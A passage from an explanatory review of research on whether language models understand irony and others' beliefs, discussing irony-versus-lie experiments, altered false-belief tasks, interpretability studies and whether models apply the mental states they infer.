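Nakassis and Snedeker (2002) also use the speaker's intention to distinguish irony from deception, but warn against treating this distinction as a theory of how people understand irony. Adults sometimes interpret ironic remarks as quickly as literal ones, so they may not reason through the speaker's intentions step by step. A good test can therefore show whether a respondent's answers depend on the speaker's intention, but not whether the respondent reasoned about it consciously.

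*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a system in which one component looks for a clash between a remark and normal expectations, and another judges whether the speaker plausibly intended to be sarcastic. The designers separated the two because a remark can clash with the facts without being sarcastic.

### One story in fourteen versions

*Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Sun and Guan, 2026) reports the most detailed test of the mismatch rule in models. The researchers took ten stories from Spotorno and colleagues' brain-imaging study and wrote 14 versions of each. In the basic opera story, Amy and Cathy often sing off key, and some of the audience whisper and chuckle. Afterwards Amy says to Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance."

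| Versions | What changes in the opera story | Ironic? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (5) | The show ranges from excellent, with long applause, to a disaster with booing | The three worst outcomes |
| Surface cues (3) | Quotation marks around "superb", a line break before the remark, or the word "however" before the bad singing | Yes |
| Earlier boast (1) | Cathy predicts a superb performance before the show | Yes |
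| Shared knowledge (1) | The story states that both women know they sang badly | Yes |
| Uninformed listener (2) | Amy speaks to Bob, who was waiting at a bar. One version adds that he knows nothing about the show | No |
| Lie (2) | Amy reports to a strict director who may dismiss singers for mistakes. One version adds that she does not want to be blamed | No |

The last column is inferred from the analysis's totals of 80 ironic stories and 60 others. The earlier boast tests the echoic account of irony, and the versions about what the listener knows test the pretence account.

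Guo and colleagues translated the stories into Chinese and recruited 300 Chinese-speaking adults online. Each person read 14 stories and gave five ratings for each:

- whether the remark was ironic
- whether the speaker believed that things had gone well
- whether the speaker wanted the listener to think so
- whether the listener would think so
- whether the speaker expected the listener to think so

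Ten models each rated all 140 stories once. They included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-4, which newer models have since replaced. Guo and colleagues converted the ratings into right and wrong answers.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Speaker's belief | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Speaker's intention | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Listener's reaction | 76.2% | 82.3% |
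| Speaker's expectation | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The models were less accurate than people only on irony. The article reports that even the best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, was significantly worse than people at it, but its accuracy works out to about 71 percent, only three points lower. Even if the 140 questions were independent, the uncertainty would be seven or eight points either way, and they came from only ten stories. The gap might therefore disappear with other stories. The kinds of error the models made are more informative.

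### Sensitivity and criterion

Accuracy mixes up two things: how well a respondent tells ironic remarks from others, and how readily the respondent calls any remark ironic. Signal detection theory separates them. It starts with the hit rate (H), the share of ironic remarks that the respondent calls ironic, and the false-alarm rate (F), the share of other remarks that the respondent also calls ironic. Two formulas then give the sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

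d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means the respondent leans towards answering "ironic", and a positive c means they lean away from it.

Suppose two people each judge 100 ironic and 100 sincere remarks. The first has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.29. The second calls far more remarks ironic, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60.

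| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| z(F) | −0.55 | 0.25 |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| c | −0.14 | −0.95 |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 151 (75.5%) | 135 (67.5%) |

By this measure, the two are equally good at telling irony from sincerity. The second person is less accurate only because he or she calls too many remarks ironic.

Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast between people and models. The table gives their values for people and four of the ten models.

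| Respondent | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.38 | 1.42 | −0.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.99 | 0.67 | 2.07 | −1.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.76 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 1.67 | −1.41 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.71 | −1.64 |

All ten models had a higher d′ than people and a much lower c. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models were more sensitive to irony but too ready to report it.

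The results could also mean that models follow the mismatch rule, calling a remark ironic whenever it doesn't match the facts. Of the 60 stories that count as not ironic, 20 describe a success, so Amy's praise is more or less true. The other 40 contain lies or remarks to an uninformed listener, with the same mismatch as the ironic stories. A program that followed this rule would call those 40 ironic along with all 80 ironic stories, giving it a false-alarm rate of 40 out of 60, or 0.67.

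A perfect hit rate has no finite z, so researchers usually replace it with a value just below 1. With a common correction of this kind, the program would get a d′ of 2.07 and a c of −1.46, the same as Gemini-2.5-Pro. The other models had as many false alarms or slightly more. The extra false alarms may come from the version in which the show goes smoothly and the applause is merely polite, which the models gave an average irony rating of 0.38.

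Gemini-2.5-Pro's totals are what the rule would produce, though this does not prove that the model followed it. The totals also show that a high d′ can be misleading here. The program cannot tell irony from lying at all, yet it would have a better d′ than people because it never confuses a success with a failure. Setting a higher threshold for answering "ironic" would help only if the models gave lies lower ratings than ironic remarks, although calling the problem a bias suggests that a higher threshold would be enough.

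The lean towards "yes" was also specific to irony. Guo and colleagues write that this lean extended to the other four questions, but in their table the models' c on those questions is mostly positive, and usually higher than people's. The exceptions include four values for the two Gemini models that appear to be miscalculated, since they are listed with a false-alarm rate of zero and a d′ close to zero.

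### What changed when the speaker lied

In the version with the explicit lie, Amy wants to avoid blame and tells the director that the performance was superb. The models' average rating for whether she wants her listener to get a good impression was 0.91, up from 0.14 in the basic story. People's average rose from 0.25 to 0.75, so the models responded more strongly than people did to her change of intention.

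The models' irony ratings fell much less than people's. The estimated drop was 2.21 for people and about 0.83 for the models. If these are changes in log-odds, as is usual in this kind of analysis, the odds of irony fell to about a ninth of their earlier value for people, but only to a little under half for the models. The models' ratings started at around 0.95, and halving the odds lowers a rating of 0.95 only to about 0.9.

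People who thought that Amy wanted to deceive the director usually became less inclined to call her remark ironic. In the models, ratings of deceptive intent rose sharply but irony ratings hardly changed, which Guo and colleagues call "intent-irony decoupling". The models' irony ratings also changed little when the listener knew nothing about the show.

The explicit lie is the clearest case of decoupling. In the other stories that count as not ironic, some of the models' irony ratings may have followed from a consistent interpretation. Across all 60 of these stories, the models failed to recognise that the speaker wanted to give a good impression in about a third. If a model judges that Amy is not trying to impress Bob, it can consistently call her remark ironic, even if the answer key classes it as not ironic.

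The other manipulations are less informative because the models' ratings were already high. People's irony ratings rose gradually with the badness of the outcome, from 0.09 for the excellent show to 0.85 for the disaster. The models' ratings reached at least 0.93 when only Cathy had sung off key, and then levelled off. An earlier boast by Cathy could hardly raise them further, so we can learn little about the echoic account from the lack of a strong effect.

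This experiment does not show that models depend on surface cues more than people do. Quotation marks around "superb" raised irony ratings significantly more for people than for models, probably because the models' ratings were already closer to the top of the scale. The effects of the line break and of "however" did not differ significantly between people and models.

### Do the models lack the underlying mechanism?

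Guo and colleagues conclude that the models imitate irony comprehension without the mechanisms that produce it in people, and that they lack the second-order theory of mind needed to connect a lie with the purpose of irony. They suggest that future systems may need a separate component for tracking what people believe. The results support the claim that the models did not use intention in their irony ratings the way people did, but don't establish that the models lacked second-order theory of mind.

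The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the models' other scores. Guo and colleagues included the question about the speaker's expectation to test second-order theory of mind, and the models scored eight percentage points higher than people on it. Correct answers about what Amy expects the director to think should count as evidence for this ability if wrong answers about irony count against it.

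The score of 96.7 percent on the question about Amy's belief shows little about mentalizing, because she knows the outcome in every version and a model can answer by looking at how the show went. The question about her intention is harder to answer this way, since she sang equally badly in the ironic story and in the lie. The version with the explicit lie reveals her motive, but the models' intention ratings also rose when the story only described the strict director and readers had to infer the motive.

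The models may also have used the word "irony" more broadly than the researchers did. Yi and colleagues distinguish verbal irony from situational irony, in which the outcome differs from what people expected. A reader could find it ironic that a singer ruins a show and then boasts about it, even if she is serious about deceiving the director. Somebody might also call any obviously insincere remark ironic. A model that understood Amy's lie but used the word this broadly would score as low as a program that followed the mismatch rule.

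The instructions may have encouraged the models to interpret irony broadly. The models had to give the probability that the remark was "irony or sarcasm", and to keep this consistent with their belief and intention ratings if the speaker's words differed from her true attitude. Amy's words to the director differ from her true attitude, so a model might have given her lie a high irony rating for that reason. The article does not mention a similar instruction for the human participants.

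The wording of the question can greatly affect a model's answers. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model, on 25 ironic stories like Hu and colleagues' and 25 in which the speaker was sincere. When they asked what the speaker meant, the model leaned towards literal meanings, giving the correct meaning an average probability of 0.95 in the sincere stories but only 0.48 in the ironic ones. When they asked whether the speaker was being literal or ironic, it leaned towards irony, giving "ironic" 0.88 in the ironic stories but "literal" only 0.55 in the sincere ones. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, but it could also explain some of the lean in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

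The models also had to give all five ratings in a single answer, with the irony rating first, so that rating was fixed before they wrote anything about Amy's intention. People saw all five questions on one page. Reasoning before answering should reduce this problem, but DeepSeek-V3.1 showed much the same pattern with and without it, which makes the order of the answers a less likely explanation, at least for that model.

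Translation may also have affected the results. Guo and colleagues adapted the stories from English, and sarcasm that sounds natural in English may sound odd in Chinese, so native speakers might have hesitated to call some remarks ironic. This could explain part of the gap in hit rates, but it does not easily explain why people lowered their irony ratings for a lie so much more than the models did. The models might also have applied an English idea of irony to the Chinese stories. Running the experiment in English could help test this.

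### People confuse irony and lies too

The human participants called 38 percent of the non-ironic stories "ironic", or about 23 out of 60. If all these errors were in the stories about lies and uninformed listeners, people misjudged about 57 percent of those stories. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since a few errors must have come from the stories about successful shows. Even so, people often gave the same answer as the mismatch rule.

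One likely reason is that readers find it hard to ignore what they know. *Perspective-taking and frugal strategies* (Deliens, Antoniou and colleagues, 2017) compared remarks that seemed sarcastic only from the participant's point of view with remarks that also seemed sarcastic from the listener's. French-speaking participants were slower and less accurate with the first kind. Amy's remark to Bob creates a similar difficulty, because the reader knows how badly she sang and Bob does not.

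People also seem to skip this effort when they can. In the same study, a clear sarcastic tone of voice led participants to stop checking the listener's perspective. In other experiments, Deliens, Antoniou and colleagues (2017) found that tone and facial expression were much less reliable signs of irony than a mismatch between the remark and its context, but let people answer faster. Most adults have a theory of mind, so using a shortcut does not show that somebody lacks a theory of mind.

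Decoupling also occurred in Sullivan and colleagues' human participants, many of whom knew what Frank thought his grandfather knew but still called his joke a lie. About half of the participants' explanations for the joke stories simply compared Frank's words with the facts, for example by pointing out that he had not cleaned up the dishes. The models made the opposite mistake and called lies ironic, but both groups could correctly answer questions about what the speaker thought and then not use those answers to classify the remark.

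The comparison shows that decoupling can occur in respondents who understand second-order mental states, but not that it has the same cause in both groups. The young people had intellectual disabilities and may not have learned that a false statement can be a joke, whereas the models had been trained on many examples of both false statements and jokes.

To help separate the remaining explanations, researchers could ask in a new chat whether Amy was lying, being ironic or speaking sincerely, without mentioning her beliefs or intentions. If the models chose "lying" for the version with the director, their earlier ratings probably reflected a broad use of the word "irony", and a clearer question would fix the problem. If they still chose "ironic" after reading a definition that excludes lies, the mismatch rule would become a much better explanation.

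## What would show that a model reasons about minds?

A model could learn to distinguish lies from ironic remarks without reasoning about what speakers think. Whether that matters depends on what people mean by saying a model has a theory of mind. In a 2025 article on theory-of-mind tests, Hu and colleagues separate the claim that a model gives the same answers as people from the claim that it reaches them by the same computation.

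### Same answers, same computation

A person who sees an action uses some computation to infer the mental state behind it. A model that reads about the same action uses its own computation to make its own inference. Test scores compare the two inferences but can't show whether the computations are alike, because different procedures can give the same results on every question in a test.

Some researchers claim, more narrowly, that f works like a theory. On this view, people have a mental model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and they use it to reason back from actions to what somebody must have been thinking. Psychologists have not settled whether people do this. People might instead imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or link visible cues directly to mental states. There is therefore no agreed account of how people compute mental states against which to compare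 a model.

Hu and colleagues explain the difference with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If the child or animal touches its own forehead, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. But an engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself. The test could still be a good one for children, because we have no reason to think that they follow the engineer's rule.

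The distinction also helps to explain why favourable and unfavourable findings coexist. Most favourable studies test whether a model's answers match people's. Many unfavourable ones alter a familiar story until the model fails, and conclude that it was never computing the answer as a person would. Both conclusions can be right about the same model. The distinction doesn't explain every disagreement, though. GPT-4 scored low on sarcasm in the MSST simply because it gave wrong answers.

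### What follows for irony

Hu and colleagues suggest that language models could provide new evidence on how much pragmatic ability depends on theory of mind. If a model interprets irony well but can't infer other people's false beliefs, understanding irony does not strictly require a theory of mind. If the two abilities are correlated across many models, they may involve similar computations.

Until that question is settled, treating a model's irony score as a measure of theory of mind repeats the circular reasoning that Bosco and colleagues criticise in research on people. A correlation between irony and false-belief scores across models would be weak evidence by itself, because newer and larger models do better at almost everything. Irony scores would have to predict false-belief scores better than, say, arithmetic scores do.

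Hu and colleagues also suggest comparing models with the Rational Speech Act framework, a theory in which listeners interpret a remark by considering what else the speaker could have said, and speakers choose words by predicting how listeners will interpret them. The theory predicts how likely each interpretation is, so a close match with its predictions would be more informative than a high test score. But the comparison would still cover only answers, not the reasoning behind them, and the version of the theory for irony leaves out the speaker's motives.

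### Altered stories

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve classic false-belief tasks, and argued that either such models have a theory of mind or the tasks do not measure it properly in people. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman rejected both options and changed the stories to see what the model's success depended on.

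In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. In Ullman's versions, she either has a reason not to believe the label or can't understand it.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
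| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

GPT-3.5 seems to have followed the label almost regardless of what Sam knew. Its answer could also depend on the spacing of the prompt. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating in the story with the transparent bag, the model favoured popcorn, at 58 percent. An accidental extra space, which changed nothing about Sam's mind, made it favour chocolate, at 53 percent.

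In 2024 Shapira, Levy and colleagues found similar failures in a larger set of altered stories and attributed the models' successes to shallow rules. In one story, a hard drive contains audio files but its label "confusingly" says video, and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues object that the word "confusingly" leads readers to expect someone to be confused. A model that treats every detail as relevant, as listeners normally should, might get such a story wrong for this pragmatic reason.

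Failures can also come from gaps in everyday knowledge. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time and found that models often did badly because they failed to infer that somebody who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. This inference depends partly on knowledge about containers, but it also depends on a basic fact about minds, that seeing leads to knowing. It is therefore debatable whether the failure lies outside theory of mind.

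Strachan and colleagues found that people also fail some of these altered stories. They could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or overlooked physical facts such as transparency. Failing an altered story is therefore good evidence against a model only if people reliably get that story right.

### Newer reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four such models on 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. The table gives the total scores for two groups of stories, with one point for a correct answer and explanation.

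| Model | Transparent containers, or object on top of a container (out of 4) | Other alterations (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0 | 7 |

The models solved most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 had failed. Nearly all their remaining failures involve the two alterations that Strachan and colleagues' human participants also found difficult, so these failures do not clearly distinguish the models from people.

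They do suggest that a familiar script can still override the details of a story. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. In its reasoning, Claude identified the story as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower would be in plain view when he came back. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room.

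A model's written reasoning is sometimes better evidence than its score. In one sarcasm story, a child is cleaning the kitchen when a packet of flour bursts everywhere, and the father comes in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Grok 3 mini's written reasoning included the possibilities that he might be sarcastic, might not have noticed the flour, or might want to be encouraging. A rule that only compares words with facts would not generate these guesses about the father's mind. Yet Grok 3 mini and Claude both lost marks on this story because they concluded that he had not seen the mess, while a model that applied the rule would have got it right.

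However, a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. De Haan and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models often left out factors that had influenced their answers.

More reasoning does not always raise scores either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four others on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. The reasoning models did better on one set and worse on another. Results were mixed on the third, HiToM, which asks about beliefs nested up to four levels deep. On HiToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 84 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 69 percent at the highest. DeepSeek R1 did much better when the researchers removed the answer options, and its reasoning suggested that it had been looking for the best-fitting option instead of working out the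 answer.

Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning can be harmful in these tasks, but their limit on answer length may explain the result instead. They capped most answers at 2,048 tokens (words and word fragments), or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. R1's errors on HiToM clustered at that length, so many of its answers may have been cut off before it reached a conclusion. This would also explain why a small Qwen model improved from 48 to 71 percent when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

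All these models have since been replaced, and similar results for the leading models of late 2026 do not seem to be available.

### Does the model have a consistent theory?

A theory of mind should let someone predict what a person will do from what they want and believe, and infer what they want or believe from what they do. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are consistent with each other, without requiring its theory to resemble a human one.

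In their first task, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers tell GPT-4o what he believes is in each container and which fruits he likes, and ask it to predict which container he will open. A second task replaces the containers with two films at a festival, one starting in five minutes and the other in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Every situation with fruit has a counterpart with films, and the researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, preferences and actual contents.

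GPT-4o did fairly well if judged only by its predictions. In both tasks, they most closely matched a set of rules that took account of Jason's beliefs, desires and costs, although the match was weaker for films. The fruit task was not very demanding, because under the rules, Jason opens the nearby box 85 percent of the time.

The researchers then checked whether GPT-4o's answers about fruit predicted its answers about films. If GPT-4o used a single abstract theory of how minds work, the correlations should be close to 1.

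| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| Jason's action | 0.48 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 |
| His desires | 0.18 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

The last test compared predictions with inferences within each task. Suppose GPT-4o reads that Jason walked past the box to the basket, and infers that he dislikes apples and thinks the box holds nothing else. When it later starts from that dislike and that belief, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. The researchers also applied a stricter standard based on Bayes' rule:

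P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m)

Here m is the mental state to infer, a is the action and n stands for the other mental states. The rule gives the probability each explanation should have, given the model's own predictions. GPT-4o fell short of both standards in both tasks, so its explanations of behaviour did not reliably fit its predictions.

This is better evidence about a theory of mind than another score, but the two tasks are not quite equivalent. If Jason likes oranges and dislikes apples, he can take just an orange from a mixed box, but if he likes romance and dislikes action, he can't watch only the romantic half of a mixed film, so he might sensibly wait for a pure romance. A perfectly consistent reasoner that made this distinction would change its prediction in two of the 27 combinations of beliefs and preferences, which would lower the correlation for actions from 1 to about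 0.78. That could explain part of GPT-4o's shortfall, but probably not all of it, and it does not explain the inconsistencies within a single task.

Muchovej and colleagues did not report how consistent people are on these questions. They ran the tests in November 2024 on a version of GPT-4o from that May. They expected other models to do similarly but tested none, so their results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

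### Looking inside a model

Researchers can record and change the numbers inside an openly available model as it processes a story. This gives more direct evidence about the model's computation than any set of answers.

The simplest method is to train a small program, called a probe, to read information from a model's internal activity. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes probes that could classify a character's belief as true or false using the internal activity of models that accept images. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it.

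Another method is to damage part of the network. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that changing a tiny, carefully chosen fraction of a model's parameters lowers its theory-of-mind scores, while random changes do not. But these parameters also help the model track the positions of words in a text, and changing them harmed its general language understanding. The lower scores therefore don't show that these parameters are specifically responsible for reasoning about minds.

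In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) instead moved a model's internal states from one story to another. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The correct answer in one story is coffee, the second drink mentioned, and in another it is tea, the first mentioned.

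The researchers copied the model's state at the end of the second prompt into the first. Copying it in the last layers of Llama-3-70B made the model answer "tea", so those layers already contained the answer. Copying it in the middle layers made the model answer "beer", which was the first drink mentioned in the coffee story but not the answer to either question. The middle layers therefore seem to hold a pointer to a place in the story, which later layers use to look up the drink. If the text states that one character can see the other, a further step adds information about what the observed character did.

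This is strong evidence that the model follows a systematic procedure in these stories and doesn't just recall a memorized answer. However, the text states who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to infer it. The same procedure might also work for tracking facts unrelated to minds, such as who owns which car.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, tested how specific such procedures are to minds. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, somebody photographs the truck before the move, and the question is where the photograph shows it. A third task uses a short computer program that copies a list and then changes the original. Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list are all out of date, but only the belief is a mental state.

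Sahin and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of heads responded to whether a belief was out of date, and a mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. On the first group's task, individual heads had similar effects across topics, with correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code.

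The researchers then calculated how the activity of 22 of these heads differs between stories about up-to-date and outdated photographs, and added that difference while the model read stories about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other location 111 percent as strongly as the difference from belief stories did. The difference from computer code was 75 percent as strong. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The difference from belief stories had 68 percent of the photograph difference's effect on photograph stories, and 36 percent of the code difference's effect on code. When the researchers shuffled the differences among the heads, almost no effect remained.

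Qwen thus seems to solve these stories largely with general mechanisms for handling records that no longer match the world. People may do this differently, since one brain area linked to mentalizing responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. But Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs, and they state that their results do not establish whether the models also mentalize. They studied two fairly small models and used three simple story templates that required no inferences about intentions or second-order beliefs.

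An ironic remark also doesn't match reality, so the same heads might respond to irony. This could help explain why models rate lies as ironic, but nobody seems to have tested it.

A successful intervention proves that the altered part of the network influences the answer in the predicted way, at least in the stories used. It does not prove that this part represents only belief, which is why the photographs and computer code are so informative. It also does not prove that the model uses the same part in a less tidy story. As Hu and colleagues point out, researchers also have to decide what a theory of mind consists of before they can recognise one inside a network.

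### Is reliable behaviour enough?

Following Alan Turing, De Haan and colleagues treat a model as having a skill if it acts as if it does. There is a good case for this. People credit each other with understanding minds because of what they say and do, without checking the computation behind it, and people take shortcuts in their own reasoning too. If a model could handle unfamiliar stories, explain its answers and predict what characters would do next, it would seem arbitrary to deny it a theory of mind just because the machinery it uses for outdated beliefs also handles photographs and every other kind of outdated record.

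Reliable behaviour in this sense requires more than current tests measure. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) argues that most tests make it obvious that the respondent should think about beliefs. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at identifying how many levels of belief a test question involved, so deciding when to think about beliefs was not what made the questions hard. A question about whether a speaker believed her own remark gives a similar clue, so a model might answer it correctly and still miss the irony in a conversation where nobody asks.

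There is also a strong argument for requiring a particular kind of computation. Ullman points out that we feel free to ignore "have a nice day" from a recording but not from a person, because we care about the process behind the words. Ullman also notes that children learn from far less language than models do, so the same test score can mean different things. Muchovej and colleagues add the practical point that no test can cover every social situation, while a consistent theory would give us grounds to expect sensible answers in situations unlike the training data.

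The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Anyone who wants reliable behaviour needs a reason to expect it in untested cases, which a consistent theory would provide, and researchers looking for such a theory have to rely at least partly on behaviour, as Muchovej and colleagues did. Requiring consistency also seems more reasonable than requiring a model to compute exactly as people do, because psychologists don't yet know how people do it.

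For irony, researchers could start with Gyori's story about John, who sarcastically thanks his brother without knowing that his brother had helped in the end. They could check whether a model's judgment of the remark follows what John believes, and whether the model then predicts that John will treat his brother coldly. In an open model, they could also alter the internal state that tracks what John knows. If the model then judged his thanks sincere, while a similar change to an outdated photograph in the story made no difference, that would be much better evidence of reasoning about a speaker's mind than a perfect score on any clinical test.

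## Do the scores tell us how well a model understands its user?

A high irony score shows that a model can interpret an ironic remark when given the facts and asked about the speaker. It is weak evidence that the model will notice when its user is sarcastic, holds a mistaken belief or wants something other than what they typed. Models often infer a mental state correctly and then respond as if they had not, and methods for improving theory of mind have brought users little benefit. None of the studies behind these findings used an irony test, so the evidence against relying on irony scores is indirect.

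### What changes when the speaker is the user

In a test, the model reads a finished story about strangers, and the question itself shows that somebody's thoughts matter. In a conversation, the model has to notice without being told that the user's thoughts matter, infer them from incomplete evidence, revise the inference as more messages arrive, and choose a reply that takes it into account.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to fix a crash. The assistant changes the code, but when the programmer runs the program, it crashes as before. The programmer writes, "Great, that fixed everything."

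A clinical story would state that the program had crashed, so the reader could compare the remark with the facts. The assistant may not know about the crash, because it happened on the programmer's computer. Without that fact, the remark could pass for sincere praise after a successful repair. The assistant would have to detect the sarcasm from weaker clues, such as the sweeping word "everything" or the irritation in earlier messages, and then infer that the repair had failed.

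If the assistant ran the program and saw the crash, the mismatch is obvious, but it has at least two explanations. The programmer may have seen the crash too and be speaking sarcastically, or may have tried only a feature that works and sincerely believe the problem is gone. An assistant that treats every mismatch as irony would misread the sincere programmer, who may be about to release broken software. The models that rated Amy's lie to the director as ironic made a similar mistake.

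The next message might help. "Any other bright ideas?" would point to sarcasm, while a request to start on another feature would suggest the programmer was sincere.

In both cases, the assistant could reply that the program still crashes and offer to try again. It wouldn't need to decide whether the programmer was sarcastic, so a sensible reply doesn't prove that it understood the remark. The interpretation matters much more when the assistant hasn't seen the crash, because if it takes the praise literally, it will treat the job as finished.

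### Inferring a belief without using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use the mental states they infer. Each of its 1,147 stories is two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must then answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might alert a model that beliefs matter. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent.

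| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

GPT-4o almost always recognised that the person in a story was unaware of something, but did no better than chance at predicting what that person would do. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control, even though the neighbour could not see the snake.

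The models seem to have predicted and judged people's behaviour from what the models themselves had read. *UserHarness* (2026) attributes many theory-of-mind failures to this use of the full story, which includes facts that the person never observed. A coding assistant is in the same position when it has read an error log that its user has not opened.

But the design may exaggerate the gap. The main character is unaware in every story, so the correct answer to the first question is always "no", and the correct answer to the third is always that the behaviour is reasonable. A model that tends to answer "no" would do well on the first question, much as LLaMA2-70B did well on the faux pas test by answering "didn't know". Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, scored 92 percent on awareness, while the 3B version scored 62 percent, which suggests that such tendencies matter. They should affect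 the behaviour question less, because its options differ from story to story. Most of the models still did much worse on that question than on awareness.

Gu and colleagues then reminded three models of their own answers about awareness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67 to 97 percent on behaviour and from 25 to 84 percent on judgment. GPT-4o improved to 83 percent on behaviour but only 42 percent on judgment. A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state hardly helped. These results suggest that the models often failed because they did not use a particular belief when it mattered. Users do not normally supply such reminders.

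*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports an even larger gap in Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 99 percent on awareness and 29 percent on behaviour. Gu and colleagues had reported 88 and 39 percent for the same model, so the size of the gap depends partly on the procedure. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63 percent. Giving the model examples of answered questions from similar stories raised it to 66 percent but lowered the judgment score from 26 to 14 percent, so helping a model use a belief in one way can make it worse at using it in another.

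The gap was much smaller on a different set of stories, where three models' scores for recognising attitudes and for reasoning about beliefs differed by less than nine percentage points. But all three had trouble with DynToM, which includes questions about how a character's mental state changes from one scene to the next. Llama 3.1 8B answered 20 percent of these questions correctly, and 33 percent after seeing examples. Each question has seven or eight options, so guessing would score about 13 percent. Of these tests, DynToM is the most similar to following a user's thoughts through a conversation. The models were all fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

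### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

All of SimpleToM's questions concern what other people know or do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, also examined what the model itself does. They use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, including the mental states behind it, and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. They measure the functional kind by regret, the number of points an agent loses by not making the best response to its partner:

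Δ = Σ (r* − r)

Here r* is the reward that the best response would earn in a round, r is the reward the agent earns, and the sum runs over all rounds.

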